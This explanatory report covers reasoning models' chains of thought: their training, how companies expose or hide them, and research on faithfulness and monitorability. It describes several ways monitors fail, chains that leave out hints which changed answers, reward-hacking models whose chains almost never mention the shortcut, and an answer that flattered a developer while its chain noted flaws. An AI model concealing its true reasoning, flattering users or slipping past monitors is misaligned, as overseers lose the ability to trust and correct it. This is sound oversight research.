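# Reasoning models and their chains of thought: what users and auditors can see, and how far they can rely on it

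## What reasoning models write before they answer

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a long working text, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. OpenAI previewed o1, its first such model, in September 2024, and by 2026 many leading models wrote a chain of thought by default. On a hard problem, the chain can run to tens of thousands of tokens (words or word fragments) and include false starts, corrections and checks. Most of it is in ordinary language, so it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Developers search it for errors and misbehaviour, and many products show users some version of it. How far anyone can rely on it depends first on how the model comes to produce it.

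### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, so a reply of 500 tokens takes 500 runs.

Each run of the model passes once through a fixed stack of layers, from bottom to top, which limits it when the steps of a problem depend on each other. Suppose five cups stand in a row and a list gives two hundred shuffles. A person would normally find the final order by working out the order after each shuffle in turn. A model that has to answer at once must do all of this in one pass through its layers, but if it can write down the order after each shuffle, it can read its last line back in and handle one shuffle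 at a time. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies, institutes and universities, describes the chain as working memory. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all leading models, a result from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only through a token that the model has written.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved this intuition formally in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without a chain, a transformer's depth limits the number of successive computations it can perform. With T written steps, that number can rise to T. A transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve, without a chain, only problems in AC⁰, a small class that very shallow circuits can handle. With T steps, it can compute anything that a Boolean circuit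 of T gates can, provided its internal vectors grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If the chain's length grows only logarithmically with the input, the transformer still can't solve problems outside AC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, similarly found that logarithmic chains add little power and that chains that grow in proportion to the input add more.

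Li, Liu and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks. Shallow models learned modular addition, which splits into parts that a model can do in parallel, without a chain of thought. The other three tasks were composing permutations (the cup problem), repeated squaring, and evaluating logic circuits. On these, models without a chain needed many layers or failed, while models with a chain succeeded once they had a small minimum number of layers.

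These theorems concern what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, but training may not find that setting. They also don't establish what the written tokens mean. Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could in principle use words in a private sense that no reader could decode. They expect readable chains on empirical grounds, because models learn from huge amounts of human text and tend to keep using words as people do. The argument also covers only problems too hard for a model to solve in a single pass. On easier problems the model doesn't need the chain, and the text may have little to do with the answer.

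### How DeepSeek trained R1

Writing out steps helps even models not trained to do it. In 2022, researchers found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question improved the answers. Developers go further with reasoning models by training them to use the chain well. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained two such models. R1-Zero learned to reason purely by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. R1 is the more polished model that followed. Both began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned only to continue text, most of it Chinese and English.

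R1-Zero's training prompt included a short template with instructions to put the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another. The model attempted each question 16 times, and the attempts differed because tokens are picked with some randomness. A program compared each final answer with the known solution and scored it 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Answers to programming problems were checked with a compiler and test cases. Attempts earned a separate format reward for using the markers properly, but the reasoning between them was not graded.

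The training algorithm then rated each attempt against its group:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all 16 have the correct format, each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right attempts somewhat more probable and those in the wrong attempts somewhat less, while limiting how far one update can move the model. If all 16 succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, with 32 questions in each.

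Over the training run, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length. This fits the theory that longer chains allow more successive steps, so attempts that use them are right more often and training makes them more common. Guo and colleagues also counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" hardly occurred early on and became frequent after step 8,000. They take this as a sign that the model learned new forms of reflection at particular stages. However, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt at step 8,200, which it says produced a jump in both length and accuracy, so the late surge in "wait" may be partly due to the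 higher limit.

R1-Zero's chains were hard to read, and some switched between English and Chinese. The model had no reason to avoid this, because a correct answer earned the same reward whatever language the chain used. To make R1's chains more readable, DeepSeek had human annotators rewrite some of R1-Zero's chains in a natural, conversational style. A language model rewrote more chains in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of these examples before reinforcement learning began. It then added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain that were in the target language. For an English question, a 1,000-word chain with 900 English words would earn 0.9 from this reward.

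To test whether the reward hurt performance, Guo and colleagues trained a much smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The chains stayed in one language with the reward, but mixed languages more and more during training without it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower. The full R1 scored 79.8% on the same AIME, a little above R1-Zero, though an intermediate version had dropped to 59.0% after training on the small set of rewritten examples.

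DeepSeek deliberately made R1's chains more pleasant to read in some ways. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I", because DeepSeek judged that users find this more intuitive and engaging. Guo and colleagues warn that the style may elicit "unwarranted trust" and say that the vivid reasoning patterns mainly reflect heuristics DeepSeek engineered.

### What a reward on the answer leaves out

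Rewarding correct final answers favors chains that help the model reach them, whether or not the chains are true. If an attempt makes an error in its third line and another in its sixth that happens to cancel the first, it can still end with the right number. Training then makes the whole attempt more probable, including both errors. This reward doesn't favor readable chains either, so DeepSeek had to add a separate one based on the share of words in the right language, which also doesn't measure whether a chain is true.

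Korbak and colleagues see an advantage in not rewarding the chain of thought directly. Developers reward a model's answers for looking helpful and harmless, so answers are poor evidence of bad intent. When training judges a chain only by its results, the reward doesn't favor a chain that looks good, so the chain may contain things that would lower the reward if they appeared in an answer, such as a plan to cheat. But the reward also doesn't require plain language, and Korbak and colleagues warn that the chain could drift away from it as developers scale up this kind of training.

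The argument fits R1-Zero better than R1. In the last phase of R1's training, DeepSeek added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness on general questions. It based the helpfulness score only on the text after the chain, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but the harmlessness score covered the chain as well. So R1's training gave some reward for chains that look safe.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested how rewarding a model only for its answer affects its chain of thought. They trained small open models on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured the chain's causal importance and sufficiency before and after training. To measure causal importance, they cut the chain off after each token, forced the model to answer immediately, and compared the probability of its eventual answer with the probability given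 the full chain. If p_k is the probability after k tokens and p_T the probability after all T, the score is the average over k of the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between p_k and p_T. A score near zero means that the answer was already settled before the chain began. To measure sufficiency, they removed the answer from the chain and had a second model guess it, once with the question and once without. If the two guesses agree, the chain contains enough information without the question.

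In the main experiment, which used a 3-billion-parameter model, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On matrix manipulation, for example, accuracy could improve while the chains shrank to vague plans with no intermediate results. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Yu and colleagues suspected that the model did not need a chain for many of the puzzles, so they trained it to answer directly. On the tasks with low scores, it did about as well or better without a chain.

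These were small models on tasks that often did not require a chain, so the numbers do not carry over to a leading model on a hard problem. At that scale, Guan, Wang and colleagues found in the OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce how well a monitor could infer a model's behaviour from its outputs. The two findings are compatible, because a reward on the answer lets the chain deteriorate on tasks the model can solve without it but encourages the model to use the chain on tasks that require it. Yu and colleagues also raised both measures by fine-tuning the models a little on good worked solutions beforehand, or by adding a reward for the two properties themselves.

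### Raw chain, reasoning summary and final answer

A model's "reasoning" can mean its raw chain of thought or a summary of that chain, and both are distinct from the final answer. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a sample request that asks for the capital of France. The model first generates the raw chain, its unedited working text, which OpenAI bills for but does not disclose. The developer can request a summary instead. In this example, the summary is titled "Answering a simple question" and written in the first person. It calls Paris a well-known fact and describes considering a hint of the city's charm before settling on a direct reply. The final answer is "The capital of France is Paris." The summary includes an option that is absent from the answer, but the reader cannot tell whether that option appears in the raw chain in those terms, at greater length, or at all.

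Raw chains can be much rougher than this. OpenAI's (2024) system card for o1, the safety report that accompanied the model, includes one with the words "We can't textual references. Possibly the best: disclaim that we don't have." Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary of a raw chain may drop the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that an observer needs to judge how confident the reasoning was, and may add coherence that the original lacked. They also describe a further layer beneath the raw chain, the model's internal activations, which are the numbers that produce each token.

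The raw chain of thought is ordinary text in the same stream of tokens as the answer, as the programmer Armin Ronacher explains in *What Is Reasoning* (2026). In OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, one special token opens the reasoning and another opens the answer, and software sorts the text into separate channels. The level of effort is set by a line in the model's instructions, such as "Reasoning: low", which the model has been trained to follow. In some other models, the software switches reasoning off by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning before the model has written any.

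Such switches helped turn reasoning from a special product into a setting. In late 2024, a user who wanted reasoning chose o1, a separate model that OpenAI had trained for it. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with downloadable weights, which also gave users access to the raw chain of thought. Developers later made reasoning an adjustable option in general-purpose models, at first often as a token budget and then as a level of effort. OpenAI's guide lists levels from "none" to "xhigh", depending on the model. GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, uses "medium" by default, so reasoning is switched on even for a simple factual question.

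### Faithfulness, legibility and monitorability

When OpenAI released o1, it described chains of thought as "far more legible by default" than activations, but said it was an open research question whether they accurately reflect the model's thinking. A chain of thought can be easy to read without being an accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the raw chain describes what determined the answer. Researchers can test it only indirectly, because nobody can yet read the model's computation in full. Causal importance, as Yu and colleagues measure it, is one part of faithfulness, because a chain that had no effect on the answer cannot be an account of how the model reached it.

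Legibility is the degree to which a person can read and follow the chain. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score it from 0, for gibberish or a language other than the user's, to 4, for text that is easy to follow throughout. Confused or mistaken reasoning can still score 4. They separately score coverage, which is whether the chain contains every step needed to reach the answer. A chain in the wrong language can get 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage if it contains all the steps.

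Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from the available evidence what a model is doing, including whether it is misbehaving. The observer, or monitor, may be a person but is more often a second model. Guan and colleagues stress that monitorability depends on both what the model's output contains and what the monitor can extract from it. Their measure multiplies the share of real cases that a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

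A chain of thought can be faithful even if a monitor can't understand it. Guan and colleagues give the example of a faithful chain in French and a monitor that knows no French. A monitor can also understand a chain that isn't completely faithful. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), a later post from the same OpenAI team, gives the example of a model doing long multiplication that skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 because it already knows the result. A monitor that knows the same fact can still follow the chain. The team therefore cares about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitoring, and considers full faithfulness too strict a standard and hard or impossible to measure. That is reasonable for a company that wants to catch misbehaviour. But a user who wants to know why a model recommended one treatment over another needs to know whether its chain is faithful, which a good monitoring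 score does not establish.

The conclusion of *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways monitoring can fail: the chain omits the information, the chain contains it in a form that is hard to understand, or the chain states it clearly but the monitor still makes the wrong prediction. Li, Ma and colleagues report an example of the third. An open-weight reasoning model examined a piece of C code and claimed that hidden null characters would make the program reserve too little memory, which an attacker could exploit. The claim was clear but wrong, because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. A jury of three OpenAI models was given the code, the chain, the final answer and a reference answer, and unanimously accepted the analysis. Two human reviewers rejected it. Over 59 such cases, the jury matched the human verdicts 42% of the time, while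 always answering "correct" would have matched them 53% of the time. Judging a security analysis takes expertise, and a monitor that fails at it might still notice a model announcing a plan to cheat, so monitorability has to be stated for a particular monitor and behaviour.

In their other case study, Li, Ma and colleagues gave models factual questions with and without a hint that appealed to an authority. On a small set of cases, a monitor correctly identified which answers the hint had changed. A simple rule that looked only at the final answers did just as well, so the monitor's success is no evidence that the chains contributed anything. Seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, so it remained unknown whether the chains were faithful.

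## What product documents say users and developers receive

Testing whether a chain of thought is faithful, or running a monitor over it, requires access to the chain, which most people who use closed models do not have. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the raw chain unreadable to customers and offer a summary instead, while DeepSeek returns the chain as ordinary text. The companies publish these policies in technical guides for developers and revise them often. Anthropic and Google both gave customers raw chains in early 2025 but had switched to summaries by the end of May.

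### What each company sends out

The guides mostly concern the application programming interface (API), through which a developer's software sends requests to a model and receives replies. The developer pays by the token and decides what to show the app's users. Users of ChatGPT or the Gemini app see what OpenAI or Google chooses to display. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, on their own or rented computers, receives every token it generates.

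According to the November 2026 version of its developer guide, OpenAI still withholds the raw chain and offers a summary on request, though for the latest models it may first require the developer's organisation to be verified. Google's October 2026 guide, *Gemini thinking*, describes a default reply that contains the final answer but no readable reasoning, and a setting that adds summaries. Anthropic's *Thinking*, from November 2026, describes a similar arrangement with more settings.

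DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, from August 2026, describes a reply with two text fields, one for the chain of thought and one for the answer. In its example, a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model writes in the chain that it needs tomorrow's date before it can call the weather service, and the developer can read that text unaltered.

The companies have published less about their chat apps. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) mentions that ChatGPT shows a summary written by a model that also blocks harmful content. For the Gemini app, the evidence is a Google product manager's May 2025 post in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum.

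| Company | Chat user | Paying developer | Operator of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Filtered summary in ChatGPT (August 2025) | Summary on request; encrypted block when OpenAI does not store the conversation; never the raw chain (November 2026) | Raw chain of GPT-OSS |
| Anthropic | Not covered in the API guide | Encrypted block with no readable text by default on newer models; summary on request; never the raw chain (November 2026) | No open-weight Claude model |
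| Google | Summary in the Gemini app (May 2025) | Encrypted block by default; summary on request (October 2026) | Gemini's weights are not public |
| DeepSeek | Not covered in the API guide | Raw chain by default (August 2026) | Raw chain |

The *Reasoning Parser* section of the manual for LightLLM, a program that runs open-weight models, explains how an operator can separate DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought from its answer.

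A guide is good evidence about the format of a reply, because developers write software that depends on that format and would soon notice an error. It is weaker evidence about the content. For example, Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the "key ideas" of the reasoning, but customers cannot check this because they never see the original.

### One question through Anthropic's settings

Anthropic calls the chain "thinking". Its API can return a "thinking block" before the answer, and the "display" setting controls the text in that block. No setting returns the raw chain. The "summarized" option provides a summary written by a different model, and "omitted" leaves the text empty.

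Anthropic's own example asks Claude Opus 5.5 for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. With "summarized", the block names Euclid's algorithm, which divides the larger number by the smaller and then keeps dividing the last divisor by the last remainder:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147

462 = 3 × 147 + 21

147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The last remainder before zero is 21, so 21 is the greatest common divisor. The final answer follows in a separate block and explains the method again. The summary contains no false starts or second checks, and the developer cannot tell whether the raw chain had any. A second version of the example, which shows the reply arriving piece by piece, summarizes the same calculation differently and opens with a full sentence instead of "Use Euclidean algorithm." Both are documentation samples that Anthropic may have tidied, so they illustrate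 the format better than the content of typical summaries.

If the developer now switches to "omitted", or leaves the setting out, since "omitted" is the default on Opus 5.5, the thinking block still arrives before the answer, but its text field is empty. Beside that field is a long encrypted string called a signature. The developer pays for the same number of thinking tokens as before. Little is lost in this case, because anyone can check that 21 divides both numbers. If the question had been which of two contract clauses takes precedence, the developer would have only the explanation given in the answer.

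Models up to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 return a summary by default. Newer ones, from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5.2, return the empty block unless the developer asks for a summary. Anthropic says it made this change so that its server can skip the summary and start sending the answer sooner. It recommends the "omitted" setting for apps that don't show thinking to their users.

Developers also can't turn off the thinking in several of these models, though they can ask for less of it. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 reject any request to turn it off. Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 accept the request only at "high" effort or below, and Sonnet 5.5 has a setting that removes the thinking before the answer but keeps short notes between actions. Even with thinking on, a model may skip it for a simple request. OpenAI likewise rejects requests to set GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning effort to "none", and the levels Google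 lists for Gemini 4 Argon start at "low". DeepSeek still lets developers turn thinking off.

Users who can't see a model's chain of thought can ask it to write out its reasoning in the answer. Anthropic warns that six of its models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, may refuse such requests, and the API labels these refusals "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic directs developers instead to the thinking blocks, which contain at most a summary of the chain. If a model complies, its account is part of the final answer, and the user can't compare it with the chain.

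When working as agents, using tools over many steps, some Claude models also write progress updates for the user. In one example, the model reports that it has found why a login token expires and is about to edit a file. Anthropic distinguishes these updates from reasoning because the model writes them for an audience. But the API returns them in thinking blocks, and under the "summarized" setting a developer can't tell them apart from summaries of the reasoning. Someone auditing an agent's logs could therefore read a message meant for the user as private reasoning. A newer setting, "updates", avoids this confusion by returning only the progress updates as text.

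### Encrypted reasoning

The encrypted string is there because models often have to reuse their earlier reasoning. For example, when a user asks whether to cycle to work, the model may pause to request the weather forecast from the developer's software. The software sends back the forecast, together with the encrypted string from the model's previous reply. Anthropic's server decrypts the string so that the model can continue reasoning from where it stopped. Google and OpenAI use similar strings. With DeepSeek, the software sends the reasoning back as plain text.

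Customers of the three American companies can therefore store a complete copy of the reasoning but cannot read it. If an agent deletes the wrong database, the firm that deployed it may have the exact text the model wrote beforehand, but only the model's developer can decrypt it. The firm's investigators have to work from the agent's actions, its answers and any summaries they requested at the time.

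OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict where a block works. OpenAI drops old reasoning when a customer moves the conversation to another family of models, a less capable model or another organisation. It describes this as "one of our safeguards against distillation", which means training one model on the output of another. From GPT-6.2 on, it also drops reasoning if someone has edited the earlier part of the conversation. Anthropic runs a similar check on its newest models and ties some models' blocks to the account that produced them. These rules would also hinder a researcher who wanted to change the question and see how a model continues from the same reasoning, which anyone can do with an open-weight model.

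### Paying for unseen tokens

All three companies charge for the full chain, however much of it the customer sees. In a sample bill from OpenAI, the model generated 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning. The remaining 162, about 14%, include everything the customer could read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $50 per million output tokens, so a reply of that size would cost 5.9 cents, including 5.1 cents for reasoning. Google's sample has 297 thinking tokens and 171 answer tokens.

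A customer can also pay for a reply that contains no text. Developers can cap the tokens in a reply, and the cap includes the reasoning, so a model may reach it before starting its answer. OpenAI suggests that developers new to these models allow at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer combined. A reply that used all 25,000 would cost $1.25 at GPT-6 Astra's price.

Even when the reasoning text is missing, developers can tell from the token count that the model reasoned and roughly how much, but not what the reasoning was about or whether the model needed 1,000 tokens for the task. They also have to trust the company's count, because they can't recount tokens they never receive.

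### When the summary is missing

Developers sometimes don't receive reasoning summaries even when they request them. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, one developer found that o3's summaries broke when the model used web search. With GPT-5, the same developer got a summary about half the time. Another participant, who said they always turned summaries off, asked why anyone wanted them. The developer replied that users would trust their application only if it showed its sources and steps.

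OpenAI answered in the thread that the fault was more common in long conversations and after tool calls, and that it had undone the change that caused it. At least two people wrote that they still had the fault. In 2026, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* reported a narrower fault, in which the "concise" setting returned nothing on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 while "auto" and "detailed" still worked. These individual reports give no failure rate, but they show that an app can lose its display of reasoning without any change by its developer.

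A blank field is also ambiguous. Google lists three ordinary causes: the model barely reasoned, the developer turned summaries off, or the reasoning involved images that have no text summary. On Anthropic's newer models, the field is blank by default. An auditor who finds empty fields in an old log should check the token counts and settings before concluding that the model answered without reasoning.

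Users can also doubt the summaries they do receive. In *Improving Clarity with 'Quote Important Thought'*, a Gemini user complained that Google's summaries change the wording of the model's thoughts, so nobody outside Google can know whether a summary is right or whether the model skipped an instruction. The user is right that checking a summary requires the original thoughts, which only Google has. But the user also called the summaries useless and asked Google to remove them, which goes too far, because a summary can still alert a reader that the model misread a question.

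### From open chains to summaries

OpenAI hid the chain of thought from the beginning. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reported on the day of the o1 preview that the API charged for reasoning tokens without returning them, and that ChatGPT showed a summary of the steps. One summary he quotes, from a crossword, mentions that 1 Across and 1 Down begin with different letters and includes the option of replacing "LIES" with "CONS".

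In January 2025, DeepSeek told developers in its API guide for R1 that they could "view, display, and distill" the model's chain of thought, expressly allowing the copying that OpenAI now tries to prevent. A few weeks later, OpenAI began to show ChatGPT users fuller summaries of the reasoning of a smaller model, o3-mini, but still withheld the raw chain.

For a short time, companies seemed to be becoming more open about their models' thinking. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, returned its full thinking through the API. Google's early thinking models had done the same, until developers found the text missing. A reply in *Gemini Thinking 1-21 No Longer Returning Thoughts (API)* confirmed that Google no longer returned thoughts through the API. Google kept them visible in AI Studio, its website for trying out models, because developers used them there.

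In May 2025, Google also replaced the raw thoughts in AI Studio with summaries. Anthropic released Claude 4 the same month, and its API returned a summary instead of the full thinking. In October 2025, Anthropic still returned the full thinking from the older Sonnet 3.7 and told customers who needed Claude 4's full thinking to contact its sales team.

Google's change caused the louder protest. Developers called it a "massive regression", and VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* collected their complaints. One said they now had to guess why the model had failed. Another had used the chains to tune agents that carry out a series of tasks. In *Massive Regression*, a developer explained that the raw thoughts let them see where the model had misread a request and correct the mistake. They also found the chain more candid than the answer,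 which praised their work and left out flaws mentioned in the chain. This is one person's experience, but it fits the argument of Korbak and colleagues that companies train answers to please and might not do the same with chains.

Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, called the change "purely cosmetic" because the model still reasons in full before Google summarises the text. His point addresses concerns about the quality of the model's answers, but developers complained mainly about diagnosing errors. For the Gemini app, he argued that very few people read the thoughts and that summaries make a better product. That may well be true for most users, but the argument is weaker for developers, who need a log mainly when something has gone wrong.

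Google conceded in *Massive Regression* that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed, especially for debugging prompts. Kilpatrick said that Google could explore bringing raw thoughts back to AI Studio and could imagine them becoming "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as models take on more complex work. According to the October 2026 guide, API customers still receive only summaries.

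### OpenAI's case for hiding the chain

OpenAI gave its reasons when it announced o1, in a passage that Willison quotes. Set out as premises, they are roughly these:

1. If the chain is faithful and legible, OpenAI can read it for signs of misbehaviour, such as manipulating the user.
2. This works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI must not train the chain to follow its content policies or to please users.
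3. A chain without that training may contain material that OpenAI would not allow in an answer, and users should not see it.
4. Showing the chain would cost OpenAI a competitive advantage.

Critics of the decision objected that the need to monitor an unaltered chain doesn't by itself require secrecy, because OpenAI could show people the chain without training on it. But commercial pressure could make secrecy necessary. Once users can see the chain, embarrassing passages lead to complaints and news stories, which give the company a motive to train those passages away.

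DeepSeek's record gives some support to OpenAI's fear. The company trained R1's chains for harmlessness and for a style it thought users would like, and it published them. One company's choices can't show that publication leads to such training, and DeepSeek could have published the chains without it. Experiments are needed to determine how much such training damages a chain.

Critics also noticed that OpenAI praised building its policies into the chain of thought in the same announcement, which seems to contradict its promise not to train policy compliance onto the chain. The two are compatible if OpenAI teaches the model to reason about its rules but doesn't reward chains for appearing to comply. Nobody outside the company can see how it separates the two in training, so the public has to trust OpenAI to keep its promise and to report what it finds in the chain.

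The concern about unsuitable content is reasonable for an app with a mass audience, since a model might work through how a poison acts before deciding not to answer a question about it. But this doesn't seem to require hiding the whole chain from everyone. DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google gave customers raw chains in early 2025. A company can also withhold only the dangerous part, as Anthropic does with a separate block type for portions of the reasoning that it encrypts for safety.

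Willison objected as a developer, writing that "interpretability and transparency are everything to me" and that hiding how a model had handled a complex prompt felt like a big step backwards. Developers can usually cope with an offensive passage, but they need to know whether the model ignored an instruction halfway down a long prompt.

OpenAI mentioned competition only briefly in 2024. Willison took the phrase to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train models on reasoning it had paid to develop. OpenAI's 2026 rules against reusing reasoning items, which it justifies as protection against distillation, support his reading. Competition best explains why companies withhold the chain even from developers who want it and could handle its contents. The business interest is real because chains are valuable training data, but it is a stronger reason to withhold them from the public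 than from an auditor who signs a contract not to train on them.

### Would the raw chain help?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubts that users lose much when the raw chain of thought is hidden. He told VentureBeat that most users cannot make sense of the raw text, and that R1 wrote 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem. He also offered the cynical explanation that OpenAI perhaps kept its models' chains secret because it realised people would notice how incoherent they were.

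His deeper objection is that a chain may be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer, however human it looks. He and his co-authors point to experiments in which models trained on false reasoning paired with correct answers learned to solve problems as well as models trained on carefully prepared reasoning. He compares a summary to the explanation of a teacher who may have made many false starts in solving a problem, but presents the solution in an order students can follow.

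This weakens the claim that the raw chain would tell users why a model decided as it did. It gives no reason to prefer the summary as an explanation, because a summary of an unfaithful chain is no more faithful than the chain. Kambhampati raises the same doubt when he asks how far such explanations reflect the model's internal operations.

The objection matters less for debugging. Suppose a developer asks for a report on sales in Georgia, and the chain discusses Tbilisi. The developer can add "the US state" to the prompt, run it again and see whether the report improves. The second run tests the cause that the chain suggested, so the developer doesn't have to assume that the chain is a complete record of the model's computation. A summary could help in the same way, but only if the summarizer kept the reference to Tbilisi.

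### OpenAI's advice to operators of GPT-OSS

Anyone who runs GPT-OSS receives its raw chain of thought, so OpenAI could not hide it. Instead, OpenAI asks operators not to show the chain to end users, and says it is there for operators to analyse and for safety research. Operators can't delete the chain as it appears, because GPT-OSS can call tools in the middle of its reasoning and needs the earlier part of the chain when the result comes back.

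OpenAI gives two reasons. The chain may contain harmful content, and it may reveal information that the operator did not mean to share, such as its instructions to the model. For example, a phone company might tell its customer-service bot to offer a 20% discount only to people who threaten to leave. The bot would politely refuse a customer who just asks for a better price, but in the raw chain it might repeat the rule and note that this customer has not threatened to leave. A customer who could read the chain would learn how to get the discount.

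OpenAI recommends that operators instead show a summary written by a model that also screens out harmful content, as OpenAI does in its own products. To make this easier, its format for GPT-OSS replies has separate fields for the raw chain and the summary, so one reply can include both. It also asks companies that host GPT-OSS for other developers to follow an existing convention and include the raw chain with the reply unless the developer opts out. OpenAI therefore accepts that developers who use its open model should have the raw chain, although it withholds GPT-6.2 Astra's raw chain from developers who pay for that model.

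This secrecy protects the operator but can sometimes harm the user. A hidden discount rule is ordinary business, but a hidden instruction to recommend the insurer's own clinics would matter a great deal to a patient, who might only be able to find it in the raw chain. OpenAI's advice covers both cases, but it isn't binding, so operators can show users the chain if they want to.

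## Experiments on whether the chain reports what decided the answer

Even a patient who could read the raw chain would not find a hidden instruction to recommend the insurer's own clinics unless the model had mentioned it there. No complete record exists of what influenced an answer, so nobody can check the chain against one. Researchers instead either plant an influence and check whether it appears in the chain, or alter the chain and check whether the answer changes.

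### How a hint test works

A model first answers a multiple-choice question with options A to D without a hint and picks, say, B. The researchers then ask the same question with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model stays with B or moves to A or C, they leave the question out of the count. If it moves to D, they assume that the hint caused the change and check whether the chain mentions the hint. The faithfulness score is the share of these switches where the chain mentions it.

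Suppose a model answers 100 questions and switches to the hinted answer on 40 of them. If its chain mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, the score is 10 ÷ 40 = 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, because the hint had no visible effect on those answers.

Some of the 40 switches may be accidents, since a model that picks tokens with some randomness can change its answer between runs even without a hint. Anthropic's researchers corrected for this in a 2025 study by assuming that an accidental switch is equally likely to land on any of the other options. Suppose the model switched on 8 of the other 60 questions to one of the two options that were neither its first answer nor the hinted one. That is 4 switches per option, so about 4 of the 40 switches to the hinted answer were probably accidents. Without them, the score is 10 ÷ 36, or about 28%.

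The assumption of equal guessing can fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a model may already have ruled out two of the options. METR gave 198 graduate-level science questions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice, both times without hints. The model got 52 wrong on the first run and answered 16 of those correctly on the second. If the second run had included hints to the correct answers, the model might have appeared to follow the hint in all 16 cases, and any chain that didn't mention the hint would have counted as unfaithful.

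*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, an Anthropic study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six kinds of hint. The questions came from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and GPQA, a harder set of science questions. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which reuses the design, Claude's chains mentioned the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and R1's did so 39% of the time. Chains that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. With further reinforcement learning on correct answers, chains mentioned the hints modestly more often, but the improvement then levelled off.

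Chen and colleagues also studied reward hacking, using reinforcement learning that made models rely more on the hints. Young reports that the models' chains still mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. This is worrying for auditors, who would hope to read a model's chains and catch a shortcut it learned in training. But a hint of this kind gives the model its answer, so the model has little to work out in writing.

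### Twelve open-weight models

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families on 498 questions, again with six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. One kind only moved the hinted answer to position A, and Young left it out of the main scores because it rarely changed an answer. The other five kinds changed the models' answers 10,276 times. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, the chains acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation.

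DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young's suggested explanations are more explicit hints, broader judging criteria, and a possible update to the model between the two studies. Whatever the cause, a faithfulness score applies only to the model, hints and judge used to produce it.

Judges disagree widely even within Young's study. Young also scored the chains by searching for keywords such as "professor said" and sending only the chains without a match to a panel of three other models. This method gave an overall score of 82.6%.

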